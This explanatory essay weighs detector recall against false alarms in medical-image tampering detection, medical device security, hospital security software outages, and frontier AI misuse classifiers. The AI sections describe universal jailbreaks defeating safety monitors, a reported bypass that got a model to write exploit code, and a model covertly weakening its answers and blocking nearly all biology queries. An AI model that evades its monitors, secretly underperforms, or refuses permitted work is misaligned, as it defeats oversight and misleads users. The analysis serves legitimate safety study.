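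Detection software does worse on images from generators it hasn't seen before. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (Solaiyappan and Wen, 2021) reported nearly perfect detection of added and removed tumours. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by training each detector on the output of one generator and testing it on others, including the one from the 2019 experiment. Its own detector averaged an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 92.0%, and 14 others averaged between 62% and 83%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered scan scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one.

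An AUC of 92% is a poor guide to a detector's performance at a low FPR. If the scores of genuine and tampered scans followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch only about 37% of tampered scans at an FPR of 1%, and the best of the other detectors would catch about 16%.

The new detector also highlights where a scan may have been tampered with, and its strongest signal fell in the tampered area about 71% of the time. A radiologist who knows where to look can check an alarm faster, so highlighting may reduce the time spent on false alarms even if it doesn't prevent any.

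*MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a detector of altered X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. When trained on all ten editing tools in the test, the detector caught 99.2% of altered images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of genuine ones. When trained on only six of the tools, it caught about 94.5% and wrongly flagged 7.1%, about nine times the earlier rate of false alarms. The test still included the six familiar tools, so recall on the four new ones alone was probably lower than 94.5%.

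### Attacks on diagnostic software

Attackers can also use adversarial examples to make a diagnostic program report the wrong disease, or none. Early results on detecting such images were encouraging. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. They found that medical programs were easier to fool than programs for everyday photographs, but that simple detectors recognised the attacks with an AUC above 98%. The attacks were probably easy to detect because they altered large areas outside the diseased tissue, which made the program's internal representation of the image abnormal.

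Those attackers were not trying to hide from a detector. *Medical Aegis* (2021) reports that attackers who made their images resemble clean ones inside the program got past the leading detectors completely. It also presents a defence that kept an AUC above 90% in most tests, even when attackers knew exactly how it worked. This is an improvement, but by the bell-curve estimate above, a detector with an AUC of 90% would still miss about 70% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Few hospitals could accept a much higher FPR if staff had to investigate every alarm.

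### From screening to tampering

Nobody knows how often attackers tamper with scans. Suppose they alter one in 100,000. The table compares a million breast screenings with a million images checked by Chen and colleagues' detector, using the error rates above.

| Detector | Cases | Cases caught | False alarms | False alarms per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening with AI | 7,950 | 6,400 | 14,900 | 2.3 |
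| Tampering, all tools in training | 10 | 9.9 | 7,600 | 770 |
| Tampering, four tools left out | 10 | 9.5 | 71,400 | 7,600 |

The fully trained detector has higher recall and a lower false positive rate than breast screening. It still produces over 300 times as many false alarms for each case it catches, because tampering is much rarer than cancer.

That may be acceptable if a missed case does enough harm. If a repeat scan and its delay did $500 of harm, repeating every flagged scan would cost about $380,000 for each tampered scan caught, or $3.8 million with the less complete training. A hospital might reasonably pay $380,000 to find a cancer erased from a scan, but not to expose a faked minor injury in an insurance claim.

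Added and removed tumours also differ in what happens after a detector misses them. Doctors usually do more tests before treating a new tumour, so they may discover that an added one isn't there, though the patient may already have had a needless biopsy and a bad fright. A scan with its tumour removed looks healthy and gives no reason for another test. Missing a removal is therefore much more like missing a cancer in screening, and the case for high recall is strongest for removals. Removals are also the changes that radiologists rarely noticed after being warned about tampering.

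But a repeat scan is a weaker check on tampering than a second test is on disease, because an intruder on the hospital's network, unlike a tumour, may alter the second result to match the first. Two matching scans would then convince the doctor that the false result was true. It is safer to compare the flagged scan with the original on the scanner, if the scanner still has it and the attacker can't reach it. This also avoids another dose of radiation and probably takes less time.

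Delay also matters because doctors use CT scans for injuries and blood clots as well as for slow-growing tumours. If the hospital's system withheld every flagged scan until somebody checked it, the less completely trained detector would delay about one genuine scan in 14. Showing the flagged scan immediately with a warning would avoid the delay, but the doctor would have to decide how much to trust the scan.

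A doctor who trusts such warnings too much may dismiss a real disease. All the genuine X-rays in Wang and colleagues' study showed disease, so in each of their 97 false alarms, the radiologists judged an image of real disease to be fake. The treatment threshold is how likely tampering should be before a doctor sets a scan aside. If ignoring a real tumour does as much harm as acting on a fake one, the threshold is 50%. After an alarm from the fully trained detector, the chance of tampering is only about 0.13%. An alarm alone can therefore justify a quick check, but not ignoring the scan.

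Frequent warnings could also make doctors doubt scans that nobody has flagged. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* argues that medical expertise depends on images normally being authentic. Mirsky and colleagues describe how a blackmailer could exploit doubt by altering a few scans and demanding payment to reveal which ones. A sensitive detector would be much more useful after such a threat, because the hospital would know that some scans had been altered. If ten scans in an archive of a million were altered, the fully trained detector would narrow the search to about 7,600 scans, probably including all ten.

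For everyday use, Mirsky and colleagues recommend digital signatures over detectors that judge an image's appearance. The scanner attaches a cryptographic code to each scan, and the viewing program checks that the code still matches the image. Changing the image breaks the match, however realistic the new tumour looks, while an unaltered scan passes. This gives high recall with almost no false alarms, and it remains reliable even when tampering is rare. The standard file format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, but the researchers had not seen a hospital imaging system that used them. Both 2026 studies of fake X-rays still recommend introducing them.

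Signatures can't reveal tampering that happens before the scanner signs the image, and they don't protect existing unsigned scans. Many hospitals also have old equipment, some of which may be unable to sign images. If a hospital treated every unsigned scan as suspicious, it would again have many false alarms until it replaced those machines.

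## Medical devices and hospital computers: when security blocks care

A hospital can usually show a doctor a suspicious scan with a warning while somebody checks it. Devices that deliver treatment leave less room for checking. An insulin pump, for example, gives a diabetic patient small doses throughout the day. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* describes the recall of Medtronic pumps that strangers could have controlled by radio. An attacker could have triggered extra doses and pushed a patient's blood sugar dangerously low, or stopped the pump and caused ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill.

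A detector that stops the pump whenever it suspects an attack would therefore do the same harm as some attackers. Keeping the pump running can matter more than blocking an attack, because the patient needs insulin whether or not someone is interfering with the pump.

Letting attacks through isn't safe either. Fu's *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* cites a computer virus that caused 300 patients to be turned away from radiotherapy. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* reports that staff at the 156 medical centres for US veterans detected 142 malware infections between 2009 and 2011, affecting 207 medical devices. That is about one detected infection per centre every three years.

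### Letting in a doctor the implant doesn't know

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heartbeat from inside the patient's chest and gives an electric shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. Doctors adjust it by radio. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) imitated a doctor's equipment with a software-controlled radio. In the laboratory, from a few centimetres away, they read patient data from a commercial defibrillator, switched off its treatment and made it deliver the kind of shock that can start a fatal rhythm.

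Making an implant ignore anyone without a secret key can stop attackers, but it can also block emergency care. A patient may collapse far from home and need a doctor who has never seen them to adjust the implant or switch it off. If the doctor doesn't have the key, the implant rejects their legitimate commands, which is a false positive.

Suppose that each year, among a million patients with implants, 1,000 need emergency care from an unfamiliar doctor and attackers target ten. If the lock stops every attack but keeps out 5% of those doctors, it protects ten patients and denies emergency care to 50. If a successful attack and a locked-out doctor do equal harm, the lock is worthwhile only if it keeps out fewer than 1% of the doctors. These numbers are invented, but emergencies are surely much more common than attacks on implants.

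Halperin and colleagues proposed defences that draw power from the incoming radio signal, so that an attacker can't drain the implant's battery by communicating with it repeatedly. One makes the implant beep when somebody tries to communicate with it. This never locks out a doctor, but it doesn't stop an attacker either, and an unconscious patient can't react to it. Another sends a key through the body as a vibration that a reader held against the chest can pick up. This lets in any doctor at the bedside, as well as any attacker who can touch the patient, though such an attacker has easier ways to do harm.

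Denning, Fu and Kohno (2008), in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, suggested a bracelet that the patient wears all the time. While the bracelet is present, the implant ignores unknown equipment. In an emergency, the doctor takes it off and the implant accepts any equipment. This design fails open, so a patient who forgets the bracelet has no protection, and an attacker could try to jam its signal so that the implant behaves as if the bracelet were missing.

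*They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues, 2011) moved the whole defence outside the body, into a "shield" that the patient wears. The shield jams unauthorised commands before the implant can receive them, and doctors remove it in an emergency. This design can protect patients' existing implants without surgery to replace them.

Such designs protect only patients who agree to wear them, so if many refuse, recall will be low however well the design works in the laboratory. For *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) interviewed 13 people with implanted heart devices and showed them ideas including wristbands and a tattooed password. Opinions differed, and some people disliked anything that would mark them as ill. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is.

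Switching off a device's radio is the most drastic option. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a software update for certain Abbott defibrillators with security flaws, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*. Radio communication could be disabled on models that could not take the update. This blocks every radio attack, but also any remote monitoring that uses the radio. Fu notes that remote monitoring may reveal malfunctions sooner and help patients live longer, so losing this monitoring may do more harm than an unlikely attack would.

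### Detectors that judge doses and connections

A device can also accept connections and look for unusual behaviour. Hei, Du and colleagues developed two detectors of this kind. Their 2010 paper, *Defending Resource Depletion Attacks on Implantable Medical Devices*, concerns attackers who repeatedly contact an implant to drain its battery, which could shorten the battery's life from years to weeks. The detector learns when and how people normally connect to the implant, and it caught more than 90% of attacks on average. Emergency connections also happen at unusual times and places, so this detector may be most likely to raise a false alarm when a doctor urgently needs access.

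The other detector, in *PIPAC* (2013), learns a patient's usual insulin doses and flags any outside a safe range. On records from several patients' pumps, it caught up to 98% of single large overdoses. An attacker who adds a little insulin to each dose over several months is harder to catch, because the doses look like those of a patient whose needs are changing.

A detector with 98% recall can still do harm if it often refuses genuine doses. Suppose 10,000 people each use a pump that gives ten doses a day, and one of them is attacked once in a year. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would raise about 365,000 false alarms that year, or one per patient every ten days. If each alarm withheld a dose, the detector would probably hurt far more people than the attacker.

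If the patient only had to press a button to confirm the dose after each alarm, which might take five seconds, the false alarms would take about 500 hours in total. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend to prevent an overdose that could kill. The pump would also need to fall back to a safe rate when nobody responds, since the patient may be asleep.

### What happened when defibrillators waited longer

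An implantable defibrillator is a detector of dangerous heart rhythms. If it mistakes a harmless fast heartbeat for a dangerous one, it may give the patient a painful and possibly harmful shock. It can also give antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid electrical pulses meant to restore a normal rhythm. Doctors call either treatment "inappropriate" when the patient didn't have the kind of rhythm it is meant to treat.

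The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether defibrillators should be slower to act (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, 2012). The trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients were at risk of dangerous heart rhythms but had not yet had one that called for a defibrillator.

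| Programming | When the device treated a fast heartbeat | Patients treated inappropriately | Patients treated appropriately | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 22% | 34 of 514 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 9% | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 6% | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

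Conventional programming was the most sensitive, and nearly as many patients were treated inappropriately as appropriately. High-rate programming reduced the number treated inappropriately by about four-fifths and deaths by about half. Deaths also fell with delayed programming, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (P = 0.06).

Appropriate treatments fell too, which by itself looks like a loss of recall. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) points out that patients did no worse as a result, which suggests that many of the slower abnormal rhythms stop by themselves. Detecting these rhythms counted in favor of the conventional setting, although treating them did little good and may have done harm. Overdiagnosis distorts the apparent benefit of cancer screening in the same way. Recall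 figures for attack detectors can also mislead when they count attacks that would have failed anyway.

Why fewer patients died is less certain. Only 71 patients died, and the trial was designed mainly to measure inappropriate treatment. The American College of Cardiology calls the results "hypothesis generating" and says that pacing, as well as shocks, may harm patients. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later paper by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, describes the cause of the reduction as still incompletely evaluated. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

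In an editorial that Stuart quotes in *AHA*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic nevertheless advised doctors to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He argued that patients would live longer overall, even though devices would miss some important rhythms.

The trial refutes the general claim that a life-saving device should always be as sensitive as possible. The most sensitive setting had the most deaths, probably because its alarms triggered a treatment that can cause injury. But the trial concerned heart rhythms and involved no attack, so it can't show where to set the threshold of an attack detector.

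Waiting also worked because many fast heart rhythms end within a minute, and even the delayed setting treated the fastest after 2.5 seconds. Uber's test car in Tempe also waited before acting, but the danger to the pedestrian in its path would not pass on its own, and the car had little more than a second left.

### Nurses who respond more slowly

Most medical monitors only sound an alarm, so a false alarm doesn't injure the patient directly. But nurses can get used to false alarms and respond too slowly to a real one, a problem called alarm fatigue. Axelsson assumed that security officers would behave this way, and a study in a children's hospital later measured something similar among nurses.

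In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct about the patient's condition and called for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87.1% of the clinical alarms were not actionable, and on the ordinary ward, 99.0% were not.

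The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond when an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80. In both settings, nurses took longer to respond as the number of nonactionable alarms rose.

Either alarm fatigue or good judgment could explain this. A nurse who has just checked a restless child several times has reason to think the next alarm is also harmless. The study didn't randomly assign alarms to patients, so it can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a patient whose real emergency follows 80 useless alarms will probably wait longer for help.

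Security alerts on bedside equipment would compete with clinical alarms for nurses' attention. On a ward where only one alarm in 100 needs a response, a message about unusual network traffic is likely to be ignored, and it may delay the response to something worse. It makes more sense to send the alert to the hospital's security staff, unless the nurse can do something useful about it, such as switching to a backup pump.

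### Three times security software interrupted care

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, reports that this false positive affected computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 and that trying to clean the file caused a denial of service. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, the antivirus program blocked and quarantined the file, which made the computer shut down.

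Fu reports that this affected 2,500 of the 6,000 computers at Upstate University Hospital in New York. About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries, a spokeswoman said that day (Deccan Herald, *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*).

McAfee had written the update to catch a real threat that attacks critical Windows files, and the company told eWeek that the update had passed its quality tests. A detector that looks for infected system files must examine files that the computer can't run without, so its mistakes can be especially harmful.

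An ordinary FPR would have been very low despite the problem. If a computer holds 100,000 files, one wrongly flagged file is a rate of 0.001%. But every computer with that version of Windows had the same file, so the same mistake occurred on all of them that installed the update. An average that treats errors as independent poorly measures this kind of risk. The detector could have prevented most of the damage, without a change in threshold, by asking for permission before removing any Windows system file.

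On 8 February 2016, a patient in a US hospital was sedated for a heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. The screen of Merge Hemo, the system that displayed the patient's vital signs, went black. The doctors waited about five minutes while staff restarted it, then completed the procedure successfully. According to the adverse-event report, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*, the cause was anti-malware software that was scanning the computer every hour.

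According to Softpedia's *Medical Equipment Crashes During Heart Procedure Because of Antivirus Scan*, the antivirus software locked data that the monitoring program needed while it scanned the files. Nothing in the report suggests that it flagged any file as malicious, so this wasn't a false positive. Because the scan ran every hour, any procedure that lasted an hour would overlap with one. The harm came from running the detector at all, so raising its threshold would have made no difference.

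The manufacturer, Merge Healthcare, investigated the event and filed the report, according to Softpedia. Merge blamed the hospital for ignoring instructions to leave patient data and medical images out of the scans. Alder (2016), in *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure*, instead presents this as the finding of an FDA investigation. Merge had an obvious interest in blaming the customer, and it could also have built a monitor that kept showing vital signs when it couldn't save them. Following Merge's advice also creates a risk, because malware can hide in the skipped folders. The exclusions that analysts add to network detection rules create a similar risk.

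The largest of the three failures began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company had checked the update against 21 input values, but the part of the program that read it received only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. The cause was a programming error, not a false alarm. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) told hospitals that day that the outage was not an attack either.

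Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, estimated the outage's effect on US hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours for signs of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up computers and demand payment. The scans found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34%. Of 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 were used directly in patient care, including systems for viewing medical images, reading health records and monitoring unborn babies.

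An interface for sharing patient records failed at 52 hospital organisations, and the median outage lasted 5.1 hours. Scans of other hospital internet addresses showed that most recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. Staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand because they couldn't reach it over the internet.

These figures come from outside the hospitals, and all the organisations used records software from one company, Epic. The researchers couldn't see whether staff had a way around a failed service, and they didn't measure injuries or deaths. For internet addresses, they counted an outage when the number responding was at least two standard deviations from its usual level. If that number followed a bell curve, chance alone would put about 2% of hospitals that far below their average in any one scan, so some of the 759 may be false alarms. The interfaces give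 firmer evidence because they had 128 outages that day, against about six on an ordinary day beforehand.

| Incident | What went wrong | False positive? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | The detector flagged a Windows file, and the software quarantined it | Yes | 2,500 computers affected at one hospital; surgery postponed at others |
| Merge Hemo, 2016 | A scan blocked access to patient data | No | A five-minute delay with a patient sedated |
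| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An update crashed the computer | No | Disruptions at 759 hospitals |

A detector's false positive rate would therefore have given no warning of two of the three. Hospitals that compare security products by recall and false alarms also need to know how the software fails and how much of the computer fails with it.

Hospitals still have good reason to run security software. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a successful attack that forces a hospital onto its backup procedures disrupts it for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. The disruption lasts over 110 times as long as the median CrowdStrike outage in Tully and colleagues' study, so preventing even one such attack can make up for many five-hour failures.

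The comparison favours the software, though, because ambulances can often go to another hospital when an attack hits only one, while a faulty update may disable the neighbouring hospitals as well. Companies can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small share of computers first. The delay gives new malware more time to spread, so the software will miss a few more attacks, but having fewer widespread failures probably justifies that for an operating theatre's computers.

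### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, on 3 February 2026. It recommends that devices detect, record and act on suspected attacks during normal use, store their logs elsewhere and tell users about unusual behaviour that might come from a security breach. The guidance isn't legally binding, and manufacturers may meet the underlying legal requirements in other ways.

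Under the guidance, manufacturers should weigh the benefits and risks of a security response before it affects a device's normal functions, rather than have the device block everything suspicious. They should do this under AAMI TIR57 or ANSI/AAMI SW96, two standards for managing security risks in medical devices. The recommendations on detection set no minimum recall or maximum FPR, so manufacturers have to justify their own choice. A single number would make little sense for both an insulin pump and a hospital printer.

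The FDA is stricter about access. It recommends that devices "deny by default", which means refusing any connection or action that the manufacturer hasn't expressly permitted. Applied carelessly, this would shut out an emergency doctor. But the guidance also suggests using a physical action, such as pressing a switch on the device, as evidence that a command is genuine. In another example, doctors' equipment gets extra privileges by using a very short-range radio signal that a device farther away can't produce. Like the vibrating key from 2008, this relies on doctors being close to the patients they treat when most attackers aren't.

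Manufacturers should also keep critical functions working when an attacker has taken over part of the device. The guidance suggests isolating programs from one another so that a compromised one can't interfere with the rest. It also calls for manufacturers to specify how well each part can work when it loses contact with the others, even for a long time, and to design devices that withstand network failures, denial of service and harmless scanning. An infusion pump built this way could refuse a suspicious command from the network and keep giving the dose a nurse had already set.

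The FDA recommends antivirus software for medical devices that run Windows and asks manufacturers to approve several products so that hospitals have a choice. It considers the software generally unnecessary on devices with small, specialised operating systems, known as embedded systems, unless they face a particular threat that other protections don't cover. Testing the approved products during a simulated procedure could reveal a problem like the one with Merge Hemo before the device is used on a patient.

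The guidance also treats false medical alarms as a security matter. In one example, a manufacturer wants to sell software that relays patients' alarms to a central nursing station, but the software lacks the encryption needed to resist a newly discovered threat. The FDA says it would probably refuse to clear the product if the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate test data, because nurses rely on accurate alarms. An attacker who sent enough false alarms to such a station could keep nurses away from patients who needed help, without tampering with anyone's treatment.

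## Misuse classifiers on frontier AI models: choosing recall and then paying for it

The most capable AI models can help a scientist develop a vaccine, and the same knowledge could help someone else make a weapon. Companies that run such models therefore use misuse classifiers. These are AI programs, usually smaller than the model they guard, that read users' requests and the model's answers and block any that might help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

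When a misuse classifier raises a false alarm, the user gets a refusal or a weaker model's answer. This rarely injures anyone and is less serious than withholding a dose of insulin, whereas a missed attack could contribute to an epidemic.

Suppose a dangerous answer about biology has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. Giving that answer does $1 million of harm on average. If a wrongful refusal costs the user $1, the classifier should block any request with at least a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, which probably includes a lot of ordinary biology. If the refusal holds up a research project and costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about one in 1,000. Nobody knows the real figures, least of all the chance of a catastrophe, so people who agree on the method can still choose thresholds that differ by a factor of 1,000.

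### OpenAI's two monitors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards on a model that could browse the web and run programs for its users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could.

The first safeguard was the model's own training. Without the monitors, the model responded safely to 87.9% of a set of the hardest prompts biologists had used to try to get dangerous information out of it. OpenAI added two monitors in case this training failed. A fast topic classifier flags content about biology, and a slower reasoning monitor then classifies that content as general science, help with making or modifying a dangerous organism, or help with a weapon. The system checks users' messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers.

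OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. This caps the rate of misses, and the resulting false alarms do little harm. If the topic classifier wrongly flags a cake recipe, the reasoning monitor can clear it without the user noticing. A false alarm from the reasoning monitor does more harm because it blocks a legitimate answer.

The table gives the results for both monitors, and for the whole system on a later model, GPT-5.6.

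| System | What it had to find | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, 2025 | Anything about biology | Sample resembling live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, 2025 | Dangerous biology | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Whole system, GPT-5.6 | Dangerous biology | Deliberately hard cases | 94.8% | Not given |
| Whole system, GPT-5.6 | Dangerous cybersecurity | Deliberately hard cases | 80.6% | Not given |

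OpenAI says it "put safety first" by favoring high recall over precision, and it accepts that its monitors will sometimes block safe uses.

The two recalls from 2025 measure different things, so multiplying them to get 80% does not give the share of dangerous biology that the system catches. The 96.0% is the share of all biology-related content that the topic classifier recognises, and most of that content is harmless. A detailed question about growing a virus may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a cough, in which case nearly all dangerous requests reach the second monitor. But an attacker who disguises the subject may get far more past the topic classifier. The 83.8% comes from hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version of the second monitor had missed, so that monitor probably catches a larger share of undisguised dangerous requests.

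The precision figures are just as easy to misread. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on a sample resembling live traffic, so about a quarter of what it passes on probably isn't about biology. But its precision doesn't show how much of the rest is dangerous. The reasoning monitor's 64.7% precision is for detecting dangerous content, but OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty, and dangerous requests are surely much rarer in real use. Suppose a million conversations about biology include ten dangerous ones, and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the others. At 83.8% recall, it would catch about eight dangerous conversations and block about 10,000 harmless ones, a precision of less than 0.1%.

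### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

GPT-5 used the same two monitors, and OpenAI repeated the 2025 figures without testing the monitors again. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI published the recall of the whole system.

Those results show another reason not to multiply the miss rates of separate checks. On the cybersecurity cases, the system caught 74.9% from the user's prompt and 79.8% from the model's output. If the two checks' errors were independent, together they would catch about 95%. Overall, the system caught only 80.6%, so a case that gets past one check usually gets past the other too. In biology, the two checks caught 87.7% and 89.7%, and the system caught 94.8% overall, compared with the nearly 99% expected if the errors were independent.

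An attacker needs many answers. OpenAI expects that making a biological weapon would take repeated, tailored help over weeks or months, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the system had an 80.6% chance of catching each dangerous cybersecurity request, independently of the others, an attacker would get ten in a row past it about once in 13 million attempts. Even a modest recall would then be enough to stop such an attacker, especially since OpenAI can ban an account after repeated alarms.

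A universal jailbreak removes that protection. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on many different requests without being redesigned for each, so an attacker can expect the tenth request to get through as easily as the first. OpenAI therefore concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks before attackers do. With the best one its automated search found, GPT-5.6 at first solved 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and it solved none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

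The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. It had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would, including the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level of concern. OpenAI still uses the two monitors and, for higher-risk uses, also uses activation classifiers, introduced with GPT-5.6. These detect patterns in the model's internal calculations that suggest a harmful answer is coming. When one raises an alarm, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. If the check finds nothing harmful, the answer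 continues. Because a false alarm only delays the answer briefly, activation classifiers can work at a lower threshold than a classifier that blocks answers by itself.

An outside test measured both kinds of error on Astra. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 542 questions written by biology experts. A model offered to the general public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, some of which are harmless but close to a dangerous subject. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the questions it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the main version of GPT-5.6. Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6.

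If one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, the break-even cost ratio for this change is

9,999 × 3.7 / 16.7 ≈ 2,200.

The change is justified only if a missed request is more than about 2,200 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. A request that could help somebody start an epidemic would easily meet that threshold. The ratio is rough because it rests on only about five additional wrongful refusals among 144 harmless questions. Ordinary users would probably see a smaller rise in wrongful refusals because they ask fewer questions that border on dangerous subjects.

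### Refusals in ordinary use

Anthropic has measured refusals on real traffic for classifiers older than those on its latest models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. The classifiers cut the success rate of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the successor system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million.

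Averages like these don't show which users are refused. If biologists send one request in 1,000, a classifier could refuse half of their requests and still refuse only 0.05% of all traffic. A virologist might find the model useless even though most users would never notice the refusals. To know how much harm its false alarms do, a company needs the refusal rate for the people who work closest to the forbidden subjects.

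### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stricter classifiers.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The classifiers block ambiguous requests, such as a request to search a program for security flaws, and the margin extends the block to requests that look safer. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

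A safety margin, which lowers the threshold for blocking, also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If requests are scored for danger from 0 to 100, those above 80 might be clearly harmful and those between 60 and 80 ambiguous. Without a margin, the classifier blocks everything that appears to be above 60, so a jailbreak that makes requests look 25 points safer would let through a request whose true score is 84. If a margin lowers the threshold to 40, the same jailbreak works only on requests below 65, nearly all of them harmless. An attacker would need to disguise a request by more than 40 points to get clearly harmful help.

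The margin is less useful against a jailbreak that hides the danger completely, because the request then looks harmless at any sensible threshold. The margin also causes false alarms for everyone whose legitimate requests score between 40 and 60, even when no one is attacking.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic says it did so because misuse could be catastrophic and because dangerous biology can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen. The company also argues that a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, delaying the model's release for everyone.

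That is a reasonable defence if the choice was between a model that refuses biology questions and no model. A programmer loses nothing when Fable 5 refuses them. Biologists could still use Anthropic's older models, so the launch left them no worse off, though they got little of what other users gained.

### Complaints at launch

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that complaints began within hours. Most of the anger it describes was about Fable 5 deliberately weakening its answers, without telling users, when it detected requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Less of the anger was about biology or cybersecurity, where Fable 5 openly told users that it was switching to a weaker model.

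Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a false alarm does more harm when it is hidden. The user may rely on a poor answer that looks like the model's best, when after a refusal they could have rephrased the question, complained or used another model. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also hold back people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. It also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

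Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, also accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests at first. The company and many of its critics therefore agreed that there were too many false alarms, but disagreed about whether Anthropic should have released the model anyway.

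### A reported bypass and 19 days offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

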